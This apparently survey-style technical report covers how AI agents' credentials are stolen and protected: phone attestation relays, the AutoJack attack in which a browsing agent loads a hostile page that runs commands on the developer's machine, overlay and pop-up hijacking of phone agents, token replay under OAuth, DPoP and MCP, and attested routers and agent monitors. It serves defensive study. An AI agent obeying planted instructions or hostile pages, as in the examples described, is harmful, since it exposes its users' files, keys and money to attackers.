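The attacker needs root access on one phone, plus a second, healthy phone that can respond at the right moment. The attack also depends on the server failing to check which app requested the certificate and never requiring the app to use the key that the certificate describes.

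Le Guevel deliberately made the first mistake by not having the server check which app the certificate named. The certificate named the app on the second phone instead of the expected app. When Le Guevel added this check in a separate test, the server rejected the certificate.

The check works because the certificate must show that the phone started with a locked bootloader and an approved operating system. Android fills in the app's name, and in that condition it reports the name correctly, whereas a rooted phone could write any name. To get around the check, an attacker would have to make the genuine app request the certificate on the healthy phone. That would normally mean rooting the phone, which would then fail the boot check.

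Le Guevel also proposes that the server send the app a new challenge to sign later in the session. The key is on the second phone, so the attacker would have to keep that phone online and forward each challenge to it. This would make the attack slower and less reliable but would not prevent it, and Le Guevel did not test the proposal. App Attest already works this way when a server requires signed requests, and some access tokens are tied to a key for a similar reason.

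#### How much the result means

Le Guevel reports no reply from Google or any phone maker. Le Guevel attributes the problem to servers' careless use of attestation and finds no flaw in Android's mechanism, so vendors had no obvious bug to fix.

The demonstration shows that the attack works against a server with these omissions, but not that many servers have them. Le Guevel writes that services "surprisingly often" check a phone only once, and suspects that many don't check the app's name, but gives no figures and did not test a commercial service. The app in the experiment was not an agent, but the result would matter to an agent provider that relied on a similar check before sending a powerful token to a phone.

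Google and Apple both know about this kind of relay. Google advises developers not to store verdicts for later use, because an attacker could reuse a verdict from a good device elsewhere. In Lou's thread, the Apple engineer described a device set up solely to produce attestations for illegitimate copies of an app on other devices. The engineer agreed with Lou that those other devices could not sign later requests themselves, because they would lack the key.

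Apple gives developers a rough count of how many different keys a device has attested in the past 30 days, according to *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026). Google has an optional measure of how often an app has requested verdicts on a device in the past hour, and its highest level starts at 51 standard requests. Both measures should help catch a device that serves hundreds of others, but they are less likely to catch an attacker who uses one healthy phone to pass the checks for one rooted phone.

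An attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need a second phone. Manufacturers of older Android phones installed the same key on every phone in a batch, so one leaked key lets an attacker impersonate any of them until Google revokes it. Newer phones receive their own short-lived certificates, and phones that launch with Android 16 use only these.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on AutoGen Studio, an experimental program that developers use to build and test groups of agents. The researchers named the attack AutoJack because the attacker hijacks a browsing agent to reach other software on the same machine.

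AutoGen Studio runs on the developer's own computer and had a local connection for starting MCP servers. The connection had three weaknesses. It ran any program named in a request, even if the program was not an MCP server. It did not require a login, even if the developer had turned on logins for the rest of AutoGen Studio. And it relied on each request's label to confirm that the request came from the same machine.

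The origin check is a standard defence when a person is browsing. If a developer visits a hostile website, the browser labels the site's requests with the site's address, and AutoGen Studio refuses them. Microsoft argues that the check fails for an agent because the agent's browser runs on the developer's machine and anything it loads counts as local. But a browser normally labels a request with the address of the page that made it, whoever is using the browser, and Microsoft doesn't explain why the agent's browser behaved differently. The argument is easier to follow for agents that can run code, because a script can label its requests with any address.

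The researchers demonstrated the attack by building an agent that summarises web pages and giving it the address of a hostile page. When the agent opened the page, a script on it contacted AutoGen Studio. Within seconds, the computer's calculator program opened, as a harmless stand-in for any command the attacker might choose. The command ran under the developer's account and would have had access to their files and keys.

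The attack worked once the agent opened the hostile page, as the user had asked, and did not depend on manipulating the model. An attacker could also use prompt injection to send an agent to the page, or plant the script in a comment on a legitimate news site.

#### Affected versions and the fix

The attack worked only on copies built from the project's main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature was added and before commit b047730. Microsoft says that no release on PyPI ever contained the vulnerable connection. Its researchers confirmed this for version 0.4.2.2, then the current release, by searching all 55 of its Python files. Elsewhere in the same disclosure, Microsoft attributes the missing login check to the PyPI version. That seems to conflict with the search, but the search is better evidence because the researchers inspected the package directly.

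The fixed version of AutoGen Studio stores the details of the program to run before the connection opens, and the connection can refer to them only by a random identifier. Requests to the MCP feature now go through the normal login check. Microsoft reports no attacks on real users, and the affected group was probably small.

Beyond these specific bugs, many developer tools accept commands from the machine they run on, on the assumption that only the developer can send them. A browsing agent on the same machine weakens that assumption because it loads content from strangers. Microsoft recommends that local tools require a login and run only approved programs, and that agents run under a separate user account or in a virtual machine.

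A device check would not have prevented AutoJack. The computer in the demonstration had no malware beforehand, and AutoGen Studio was Microsoft's own code. Apple extended App Attest to Macs with macOS 27, and a Mac in the same position could have passed the check with all its system protections on.

### Hostile apps on healthy phones

Phone agents can also be vulnerable on unrooted phones. Wu, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had only an ordinary app on the victim's phone, perhaps with permission to draw over other apps. They tested the nine agents against 11 kinds of attack. The worst agent was vulnerable to eight, and two attacks worked on all nine agents. In one, the hostile app covered the screen with an invisible layer that intercepted the agent's taps. In the other, it interrupted the agent with pop-ups.

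Five of the nine agents that the paper calls "widely deployed" are published frameworks such as AutoDroid and AppAgent, which mainly interest researchers and developers. The other four are unnamed commercial products. The tests date from 2025, and the makers may have improved their agents since. Two phone manufacturers thanked the researchers for reporting the problems.

An optional Google check may help here by reporting to an app's server whether other apps on the phone could capture the screen, draw over the app or control it. But many phone agents rely on the same permissions, because they tap and type through Android's accessibility services, which exist to help disabled people use their phones. Google omits an accessibility service from the result only if the service has passed an extra review. A bank that rejected every phone with an app that could control others would therefore probably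 block many of its customers' agents along with the malware.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Neither Le Guevel nor Wu, Wang and colleagues report a confirmed attack on an agent through a rooted or jailbroken phone, and the guidance from Apple, Google and A-SIT Plus describes none. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim might have no reason to suspect the phone.

The confirmed thefts of agent credentials, such as the OpenClaw files, have come from ordinary computers. One plausible reason is that a program on most computers can read many of the files that belong to the same user's other programs, so malware on a laptop already has much of the access that it could get on a phone only through rooting. Coding agents also run mostly on computers. If phone agents become equally common and hold equally valuable tokens, attackers will have more reason to target them.

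### Whether to block rooted phones

Some people have good reasons to root a phone. Le Guevel's work depends on it, because a security analyst needs to watch apps while they run. Other owners want to choose the operating system or keep using a phone that its manufacturer no longer updates. A-SIT Plus observes that an owner who modifies an app on their own phone and can reach only their own data does not put other users' privacy at risk. A ban on rooted phones would shut out these owners, but an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw could still get in.

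A service can make finer distinctions than rooted or not rooted. Android's hardware attestation has a separate category for phones with a locked bootloader and an operating system the owner has chosen. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with low or moderate risk could accept such phones if they recognise the operating system. Play Integrity's standard label is less flexible because it requires a system certified for the manufacturer.

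Services can also save the strictest checks for the actions that matter most. Apple expects developers to require signed requests mainly for sensitive or paid content, and advises them to assess the risk before blocking anyone. A payment company could let an agent on a rooted phone look up exchange rates, but let it send money only from a device that passes the company's checks. MITRE's *Attestation* (2019) is stricter and advises companies to keep any device that fails attestation away from their systems, which is easier to justify when the company owns the phones.

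Limiting checks to risky actions is probably the best compromise for most consumer services, but it protects actions better than data. Hostile software on a rooted phone can still read whatever the agent reads. If the agent's token also permits payments, an attacker may be able to copy it and pay from another device, even if the agent only used it to look up exchange rates. The service would therefore need to check the phone both before issuing a token that permits payments and before accepting a payment, or give unverified phones a token that doesn't permit payments.

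## Protocol analysis: when a stolen credential can be replayed

A thief can use a stolen credential only if the thief has a copy, the copy is still valid, the service that receives it accepts it, and the service requires no further proof. The tokens stolen from Drift met all four conditions until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them. OAuth, the standard that connected Drift to Salesforce, now has defences against most of these conditions, and companies can add others.

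| Condition for replay | Defence that removes it |
|---|---|
| The thief has a copy | A credential broker or secure hardware that keeps the secret away from the agent |
| The copy is still valid | Expiry, revocation and refresh-token rotation |
| The service accepts it | Restriction of the token to one service |
| The service demands no further proof | Sender-constrained tokens, using mutual TLS or DPoP |

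### Expiry, revocation and rotation

If a thief copies a token at a random moment, it has on average half its lifetime left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Short lifetimes also make old logs and backups much less dangerous, because nearly every token in them has expired.

Revocation ends a token early, but how quickly it takes effect depends on how services check tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes two methods. A service can check a signed token itself, or it can ask the authorization server that issued the token whether it is still active. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time cannot detect a revocation, so it may keep accepting a stolen token until the token expires.

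An agent with short-lived access tokens usually needs a refresh token to renew them, and a thief may copy that too. Under refresh-token rotation, the authorization server replaces the refresh token each time the agent uses it and cancels the old one. If the thief uses a copied refresh token first, the agent's next attempt fails, and the server can treat the reuse as a sign of theft. This works less well if the agent is idle, such as a personal agent its owner has stopped using, because the thief could keep renewing the token while the agent never submits the old one.

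Rotation matters most for public clients, which are programs with no credential of their own. An agent installed on many people's laptops is often a public client, because anyone with a copy could read any secret inside the program. An agent service that runs on a company's own servers can keep a secret and has to present it along with the refresh token, but an attacker who gets into those servers may find both.

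### Restricting a token to one service

An authorization server can specify a token's audience, the service it is meant for. Suppose an agent sends a token to a calendar service that an attacker has taken over. If the token names the calendar service as its audience, a payroll service that checks the audience will reject it. The restriction does not help if an attacker uses a stolen token at its intended service, as the Drift attacker did with Salesforce tokens.

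Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments. They consider it more robust to tie a token to its sender, which protects the token at every service that checks the tie. OAuth has two standard ways to do this.

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key, which never leaves the client.

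Campbell and colleagues protect tokens with mutual TLS, in which the client and server each prove their identity with a certificate. When the agent requests a token over such a connection, the authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. A service that later receives the token rejects the request unless the certificate on the connection matches the hash. A thief who has only the token can't use it, because setting up a matching connection requires the certificate's private key.

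The certificate does not have to come from a recognised authority. A public client can make its own, because the certificate only has to show that the same key holder has returned, not who the holder is. In practice, the main difficulty is that the service has to request a certificate before it sees the token, so it must know in advance which connections need one. Browsers also handle client certificates badly, which is one reason Fett and colleagues give for designing an alternative.

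### DPoP

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection, so it works with ordinary TLS.

The agent first creates a key pair, with a private key k and a public key P. When it asks for a token, it sends P and a signature made with k. The authorization server issues a token that contains, or is linked to, the key's fingerprint:

fingerprint = SHA-256(P)

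For every later request, the agent signs a new proof:

proof = Sign(k, [method, address, time, identifier, SHA-256(token), nonce])

The method is the request type, such as GET for reading data or POST for submitting it. The nonce is an optional, unpredictable value from the server. The public key P is sent with the proof so that the service can check the signature.

| Part of the proof | What it hinders |
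|---|---|
| Method and address | Use of a captured proof for another type of request or at another address |
| Time | Use of an old proof |
| Unique identifier | A second use of the same proof, if the service remembers identifiers |
| Hash of the token | Use of the proof with a different token |
| Server nonce | Use of proofs that somebody made in advance |

The standard lists twelve checks for the service, which must refuse the request if any of them fails. Several cover the form of the proof, for example that the request contains only one proof and that the proof uses an acceptable signature method. The others confirm that the signature matches P, that P has the fingerprint recorded for the token, and that the method, address, time, token hash and any nonce are correct.

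None of the twelve checks requires the service to remember identifiers it has seen. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes, and say a service can store identifiers during that time to prevent reuse. They leave storing identifiers optional because a large service may run on many machines that don't share records.

The proof also does not cover the request body, where a payment instruction would normally put the amount, or the part of the address after a question mark, where a search often puts its terms. Somebody who captured a fresh proof for reading one customer's record might therefore be able to read another's. Apple's App Attest can cover the whole request, as in the earlier payment example. Fett and colleagues chose to sign less because programs that relay web requests often make harmless changes to them, which would invalidate a broader signature.

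A service that does not support DPoP is a larger gap, because it will probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, but leaves a stolen token unprotected at any service that has not been updated.

### A token copied at 10:00

Suppose an agent gets a token at 9:30 and uses it at 9:59. The agent's debugging log records the whole request, and a thief copies the log at 10:00. The service accepts DPoP proofs for up to five minutes, and nobody notices the theft.

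| Token | What the thief can do | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day bearer token | Anything the token permits | Nearly 90 days later |
| One-hour bearer token | Anything the token permits | 10:30 |
| One-hour DPoP token, private key elsewhere | Reuse the logged proof with the same method and address, if the service allows repeats | 10:04 |
| One-hour DPoP token, private key in the same stolen folder | Anything the token permits, with newly signed proofs | 10:30 |

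The one-hour bearer token is much safer than the 90-day one, but half an hour would have been more than enough for the Drift attacker's export from Cloudflare. With DPoP, an attacker can replay a stolen proof for only a few minutes and for only one type of request. A service that records the identifiers of used proofs would reject even that replay, because the agent had already used the proof.

The last row shows that DPoP's benefit depends on where the private key is stored. If the key is an ordinary file beside the log, malware that copies the folder gets everything it needs. The infostealer that took an OpenClaw folder got both a token and a private key. If the folder also contains a refresh token, a thief with the key can renew access after 10:30, because the agent uses the same key for renewal. Copying the folder would not have taken a key stored in secure hardware, like the kind in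 phones.

### An attacker inside the running agent

Now suppose the attacker has malicious code running inside the agent from 10:00 until somebody removes it at noon. During that time, none of the four tokens gives much protection. The code can use the agent's current token and request a new one when it expires. Even if the private key is in secure hardware, the code can get signatures from it just as the agent does. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP's security "is no longer guaranteed" once an attacker can run code in the client.

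The service cannot distinguish these requests from the agent's own because it receives a valid token and a fresh proof from the right key, often from the agent's usual address. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework package tried something similar by requesting new tokens from the cloud on behalf of the machine it was running on.

The attacker's remaining access after noon depends on the defence. The table covers the case where the attacker obtained a new one-hour token just before being removed but did not copy a refresh token.

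| Token | Latest use after removal at noon |
|---|---|
| 90-day bearer token | Nearly 90 days later, unless the owner revokes it |
| One-hour bearer token | 13:00 |
| One-hour DPoP token, key in an ordinary file | 13:00 |
| One-hour DPoP token, key in secure hardware, no server nonce | 13:00, using proofs made in advance |
| One-hour DPoP token, key in secure hardware, with server nonces | Shortly after noon, when the last nonce expires |

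The agent's machine chooses the time in each proof, so it can sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs a batch of proofs with future times on an office computer and takes them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. A server nonce prevents this because nobody can sign a value the server has not yet issued. Without nonces, the proofs still stop working when the current token expires, because each one contains that token's hash.

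A copied refresh token makes the theft of a bearer token worse, because the attacker can renew access until the owner revokes the refresh token. It is far less useful against a public client that uses DPoP with a hardware key. The attacker could prepare proofs in advance for the renewal request, but not for using the new access token, because those proofs must include the token's hash, which can't be known until the token is issued.

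An attacker inside the agent can also get the authorization server to tie new tokens to the attacker's own key. Fett and colleagues describe malicious code that does this by replacing the agent's signing functions. In a web application, the code might instead start a new authorization that needs no action from the user. Either way, the attacker can then use the tokens from another machine while the agent is offline. Cleaning the agent's machine would not end this access, so the owner also has to revoke the tokens.

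Short credential lifetimes and key binding are still worth having on a machine that might be compromised. They force the attacker to stay there or keep coming back, which gives the owner more chances to notice the intrusion. They do not reduce what the attacker can do in the meantime, which depends on the agent's permissions and any limits that another machine enforces.

### The formal analysis of FAPI 2.0

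FAPI 2.0 is a strict version of OAuth for high-risk uses such as banking and health records. It requires sender-constrained tokens, using either mutual TLS or DPoP. The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind it, approved the final version on 22 February 2025, according to *Implementer’s Guide* (Postnikov, 2025). The foundation's working group asked three researchers at the University of Stuttgart to look for flaws while it was still writing the standard.

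#### What the researchers assumed and proved

The attacker in the final version is strong in most respects. *FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model* (Fett, 2025) lets the attacker control the network, run websites, send users links and even operate one of the authorization servers. The attacker can also read the request that starts an authorization, and read requests to a service after the service has processed them, which includes reading them from a log as in the example above.

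The standard has three kinds of security goal. An attacker must not be able to access another person's data, log in as another person, or trick a user into logging in under the attacker's identity or using the attacker's data. A user tricked in this way might upload private documents to the attacker's account.

Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, in *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, built a mathematical model of the browsers, servers and messages involved. The model treats cryptography as perfect. For example, it contains the rule

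dec(enc(m, pub(k)), k) = m

which means that somebody with the private key k can recover a message m encrypted with the matching public key. The model gives the attacker no way to recover m from the encrypted message without k. The researchers then tried to prove by hand that each goal held against everything the attacker could do. When a proof failed, the missing step often pointed to an attack.

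#### The flaws

The analysis found seven kinds of attack, three of them completely new. The other four resembled known attacks on related protocols, even though the working group included experienced specialists who had tried to avoid them.

One new attack exploited DPoP's optional checks. An attacker who read a request in a log could send its token and proof again, and the standard did not require the service to refuse them. In a variant, the attacker blocked the original request and sent the copy first, so even a service that remembered the identifiers of used proofs would have accepted it. Neither version works against mutual TLS, because the attacker cannot set up a connection with the client's key.

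In the Cuckoo's Token attack, which resembles known attacks on related protocols, an attacker gets an honest application to use a stolen token. The attack matters for hosted agents because they act for many users and connect to many services. The attacker first copies a victim's token, which can't be used without the application's key. The attacker then opens an account with the same application and connects it to an authorization server that the attacker runs. When the application asks this server for a token, the server returns the victim's. The application signs the next request with its own key and delivers the victim's data to the attacker's account. Key binding doesn't prevent this because it checks that the application holds the right key, not which user the application is acting for.

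In the other two new attacks, the attacker tricked an honest application into sending its token requests to an address the attacker controlled. The working group prevented both by requiring applications to get the address for these requests from the authorization server's published settings.

#### What the proof covers

The working group made some of the other fixes optional. Hosseyni and colleagues had proposed mandatory single-use server nonces against the DPoP attack, but the final standard describes the attack and several remedies without requiring any of them. The fix for Cuckoo's Token is also optional, because the group thought the attack needed a powerful attacker and conditions that many systems don't have. In one case the group found no practical fix and narrowed the attacker model to exclude an attacker who can read the authorization server's reply as it passes through the user's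 browser.

The researchers then proved that the amended design meets the goals. The OpenID Foundation (2025) describes the final profile as "proved by formal analysis to meet the stated attacker model", but Hosseyni and colleagues state that their results apply only to implementations that include the optional fixes. The proof therefore does not cover a bank's system that follows every mandatory rule but leaves out single-use nonces.

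Two exclusions matter even more for agents. Fett's attacker model leaves out compromised browsers and operating systems, as well as secret keys disclosed by mistake, so the proof does not cover an attacker inside the running agent. FAPI 2.0 also excludes public clients, because the working group knows of no way to secure them equally well. Many agents on people's laptops could therefore not use it without a server that holds a credential for them.

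### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that holds secrets for an agent. There are two main designs. In one, the broker checks the agent's identity and gives it a short-lived credential, which malicious code in the agent can copy. In the other, the broker prevents copying by keeping the credential and adding it to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent can ask for an email to be sent without ever seeing the key to the email account.

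The broker also has to recognise the agent, and a stored password for this purpose would be another secret to steal. Otsuka and colleagues describe an alternative in HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets. Since version 1.21, Vault has accepted identities issued under SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a short-lived certificate after checking the program's properties. An attacker who has taken over the program can also use its certificate, and the broker will accept the attacker's requests.

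*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends going further, to "zero standing privilege", where an agent receives access for one task and loses it afterwards. This would protect an idle agent well, but a compromised agent could still request access for a task nobody had given it, unless the broker could check the task with someone other than the agent.

A broker may be most useful for enforcing limits that the agent cannot remove. It could send payments only to known suppliers, cap the daily total, or ask a person to approve large payments on another device. An attacker who controls the agent could still misuse the broker within those limits. The broker can also keep a request log that the attacker cannot edit from the agent's machine.

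A broker has the disadvantage of gathering many secrets in one place, much as Drift did. A LiteLLM router is partly a broker, and the flaw described earlier let any of its users obtain the provider keys.

### What MCP requires

For many agents, these questions arise in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its current authorization rules date from 28 July 2026. In September, *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described that revision as the latest.

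Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Its rules apply to MCP servers that agents reach over the web. A server that the agent starts on the same machine and communicates with directly should take its credentials "from the environment", which usually means environment variables. The stealer in Microsoft's agent-framework package searched environment variables for secrets, so keeping credentials there gives little protection against malware on the machine.

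When a web-based MCP server uses authorization, the agent's software must name that server both when it requests permission and when it requests a token. The server must check that each token was issued for it and reject any other.

The server must also not forward the agent's token to another service. If an MCP server for calendars needs data from Google, it has to get a separate token from Google. Forwarding the agent's token would work only if Google accepted tokens meant for other services, and then a thief could use a stolen one there too. The rule limits which services will accept a stolen token, but an attacker who takes over the MCP server can still use the Google tokens stored there.

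Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that audience restriction depends on support from the authorization server, which MCP does not control. Agents must send the MCP server's name anyway, so that the protection works once the authorization server supports it.

MCP's rules on token theft are less strict. Agents send their access tokens as bearer tokens, and the standards underlying the authorization rules include neither mutual TLS binding nor DPoP. Authorization servers must rotate refresh tokens for public clients, and they should issue short-lived tokens but don't have to. A token stolen from an MCP deployment that follows all the recommendations can therefore be replayed in roughly the same way as the one-hour bearer token copied at 10:00. MCP requires the measure that Fett and colleagues found cumbersome but omits the one they preferred, probably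 because bearer tokens are much easier for developers of small MCP servers to support.

Tokens can also gain permissions during a job. An agent should start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses an action. Under the rules, it should include its earlier permissions in each new request so that it doesn't lose any. A token stolen late in a long session may therefore permit much more than one stolen at the start.

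The July revision did strengthen protection against confusion between authorization servers. An agent may have accounts with a dozen of them, and one dishonest server could try to obtain a code or token that belongs to another. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* quotes the designers as calling such attacks "more prevalent in MCP's single-client, many-server deployment pattern". The agent must now record which server it expects an answer from and compare any server name in the reply with that record. The Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires the agent to store its credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

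### Standards for agent identity

A company may also want to decide which services its employees' agents can use, rather than risk an employee choosing "Allow All", as the Vercel employee did for Context.ai. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, an addition to MCP that moves this decision from the individual to the organisation. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) reports that a related feature for companies followed on 18 June 2026.

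Standards for identifying the agent itself are less advanced. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed them in April 2026 and judged only SPIFFE and a related effort, WIMSE, ready for production. These identify a running program but don't determine what it may do. A broader proposal for agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, still had unfinished security sections. The US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper without implementation instructions.

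Delegation is the hardest part. Suppose a person asks an agent to arrange a trip, and the agent hands the hotel booking to a second agent, which uses a third to pay. The payment service should be able to verify who started the chain and that each agent passed on no more authority than it had. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single step well but has no deployed standard for verifying the whole chain. MCP's July rules define roles for a client, a server and an authorization server, but not for a chain of agents acting for one another. Without a standard, an agent may pass its bearer token to the next one, which creates another copy for an attacker to steal.

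## Formal models and prototypes: proving which software an agent runs

A private key in secure hardware identifies a machine, but not the software using the key. Before a credential broker pays a supplier on an agent's behalf, its owner may want to know whether the request comes from the agent the company installed or from an altered copy. Remote attestation can provide evidence about which software is running, and several research groups have built or simulated ways to use it or something similar for agents.

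### How remote attestation works

Attestation of a server usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operator. The isolated area is often called an enclave. The router built by Xie and colleagues uses a fairly typical procedure:

1. The client decides in advance which software to accept and records its hash, m*.
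2. When the machine loads software into the enclave, the platform computes a hash, m, of the exact image. Changing one byte of the image would change the hash.
3. The enclave presents a certificate, cert, for encrypted connections. Only the enclave holds the matching private key.
4. A verifier, which is a program on the client's side, sends a fresh nonce, n.
5. The hardware signs a statement that contains all three values:

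statement = Sign(k, [m, n, H(cert)])

Here H is a hash function and k is a signing key that the verifier can trace back to the platform's maker.

6. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the enclave is not in debugging mode. It then checks that m equals m*, that n is the number it sent, and that H(cert) matches the certificate on the connection it is using. If every check passes, it sends the data or credentials over that connection.

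The order matters because some other attested routers let the client check the statement only after sending its request. By then, a dishonest operator may already have read any passwords in the request.

### Without the nonce or the connection key

If the signed statement left out H(cert), a dishonest operator could run the approved software in a genuine enclave alongside a second router that reads everything. When a client connected to the second router, the operator would pass the nonce to the enclave and return its genuine statement. The remaining checks would pass, and the client would send its request to the wrong program. Le Guevel's rooted phone fooled a server in much the same way, with a certificate from a healthy phone. Including H(cert) prevents the router attack because the second router can't use the enclave's certificate without the matching private key.

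Leaving out the nonce does less damage. The operator could present an old statement, so the client would not know whether the enclave was still running. The operator still could not read the traffic without the enclave's private key. But if that key leaked, a client shown the old statement would still trust the key.

Xie and colleagues used ProVerif, an automated protocol checker, to test the effect of omitting the connection key or the nonce in a formal model of their router. The full design passed on all five properties. Without the connection key, the proof of every property failed at least in part, including the secrecy of the request. Without the nonce, the only failures concerned whether each check belonged to the right session, and the proof of secrecy still held.

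### An attested router

Researchers have caught a few router operators altering replies, and any operator of an ordinary router could do so. Xie and colleagues' router denies the operator access to the text. Only a small relay runs in the enclave, while the operator's ordinary software still handles logins, chooses which provider account to use and records usage for billing. A helper program on the client's machine performs the attestation and holds back each request until the attestation succeeds.

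The enclave image, which the hardware hashes, also contains a fixed list of provider addresses. The operator can choose an entry by name but can't supply a new address. The tested version had only three entries.

#### What the proofs cover

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality through a guessing game. The operator chooses two requests, the client secretly sends one of them, and the operator tries to tell which it was by watching everything outside the enclave. The router keeps requests confidential if

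|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to help any attacker with realistic computing power. The two requests must have the same length and produce the same timing and token counts, because the operator can see those.

Their definition of faithful relay is

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ ε

Here b is the request the client sent, b′ is what the provider received, r is the provider's reply, and r′ is what the client accepted. The operator can still block a request or cut off a reply, but the client will see that the exchange failed.

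The researchers prove that the operator's advantage in the guessing game is no greater than the sum of five terms. Each term is an attacker's advantage in breaking one part of the system: the enclave's isolation, its correct execution, the signatures on its statements, its connection to the client or its connection to the provider. If someone obtains a key that can sign false statements, one of the terms is no longer small, and the bound no longer guarantees that the operator's advantage is small.

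The proofs also assume that the relay's code copies every byte and leaks nothing. The researchers support this assumption with tests and code review, but leave a full machine-checked proof for future work.

#### Tests and costs

Xie and colleagues built the router on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service from Amazon. They tried the four attacks from the earlier survey of routers, which were altering a command, swapping a package name, waiting for a trigger before attacking, and copying secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and none on the attested one. This was expected because each attack requires readable traffic. The tests confirm that the design removed the operator's access, but they don't measure how often a more sophisticated attack would succeed.

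The trusted relay, which has 851 lines of code, added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and the checks around it account for only 2 milliseconds. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. Opening an attested session takes another 12 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the time the providers took to answer short test requests, which was about a second.

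#### What the router does not protect against

The design assumes that the provider and its model are honest, so the router would deliver a harmful command from the provider unchanged. The design also does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. It does not protect the developer's own computer, where malware could read a request before the helper program encrypts it.

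The operator can also learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted data. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that used this information to reconstruct parts of a chatbot's replies. A router operator is in a better position to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because the operator sees every connection and can generate practice data through its own accounts. The enclave could pad the data to disguise its size, but the prototype doesn't do this.

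### A whole agent in the cloud

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that goes further by attesting the agent as well as its connection to the model. Omega runs several agents inside a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold an entire operating system. The model runs on an Nvidia graphics processor with similar protection.

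The user first checks the platform using a signed statement that covers the user's nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's attestation, and a hash of the key for the encrypted connection. After each task, Omega produces another statement with hashes of the model, the rules the agent ran under, the user's input and the result. The user can therefore check which input and software produced a particular answer.

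Measuring everything takes time. The researchers report 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output:

8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 25.7 seconds

Omega measures the parts that rarely change once and reuses the results, so most tasks avoid most of this delay.

Omega also checks each tool call against rules that the agent cannot edit. In one example, a hidden instruction tells a shopping agent to buy guitars in pairs, and a rule that permits only one purchase stops the second order. These checks are useful even if the agent is running the approved software, because a hostile web page can still mislead it.

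Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, another automated checker, to prove that if a user accepts Omega's statement, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware makers' attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies its agents and models.

The prototype ran on real AMD and Nvidia hardware, but without the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from Omega's own software. The researchers estimate that adding these levels would slow tasks by at most 0.03%. They also turned off trusted boot, which measures each component as it starts. The experiments therefore give a good idea of the design's speed but did not test whether its isolation holds.

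### Checking what an agent does

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) check signed records of an agent's actions instead of hashes of its code. The model proposes an action, and a gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision. A separate component, the effector, carries out approved actions, and only it has the credentials to do so. A recorder signs an entry for each step and links it to the previous entry with a hash.

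In their example, an agent looks up a company's recent share price. The agent's contract, here a machine-readable statement of what it may do, permits price lookups, but the gateway denies any attempt to place an order with a broker. If somebody later changes the price data in the record, the hashes no longer match.

The validator accepts a record if it is well formed and passes five checks. The contract must have been in force, and the gateway must have approved every action that changed something. Nothing may have changed after a denial, the chain of entries must be intact, and the recorded inputs must match the declared ones. Rhodes and Kang bound an attacker's chance of getting a false record accepted by

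cryptographic failure + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The last three terms are the chances that an action is missing from the record (ε_tc), that an input was not declared, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. They depend on how well a company runs the system, and the paper gives no values for them. ε_tc matters most for stolen credentials, because a thief who copied the effector's key could use it from another machine without creating an entry, and the existing record would still pass every check.

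Rhodes and Kang built a prototype on one machine, where it added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. It rejected every record in 10,000 trials where an action bypassed the gateway and another 10,000 where someone had altered the record. They acknowledge that the design guarantees this result as long as nobody forges a signature. An attacker who controlled the machine running the gateway and recorder could sign any entry, so those two components would be good candidates for hardware attestation.

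#### Agents on supercomputers

Many users share a supercomputer's storage and processors, and an agent there usually has all of its owner's permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors such agents while they work. It is unrelated to Xie and colleagues' router, which is also called AEGIS.

Part of the monitoring runs in each machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and tracks which files an agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how much data it moves. Every second, a collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with a profile of what the task should involve. The verifier can have the system slow, suspend or end the job.

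Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation, but the evidence comes from software, and they assume that the kernel and the collector are trustworthy. An attacker who controlled the operating system could falsify the summaries. The method is better suited to detecting an agent that has followed hidden instructions, or a malicious package without administrator rights.

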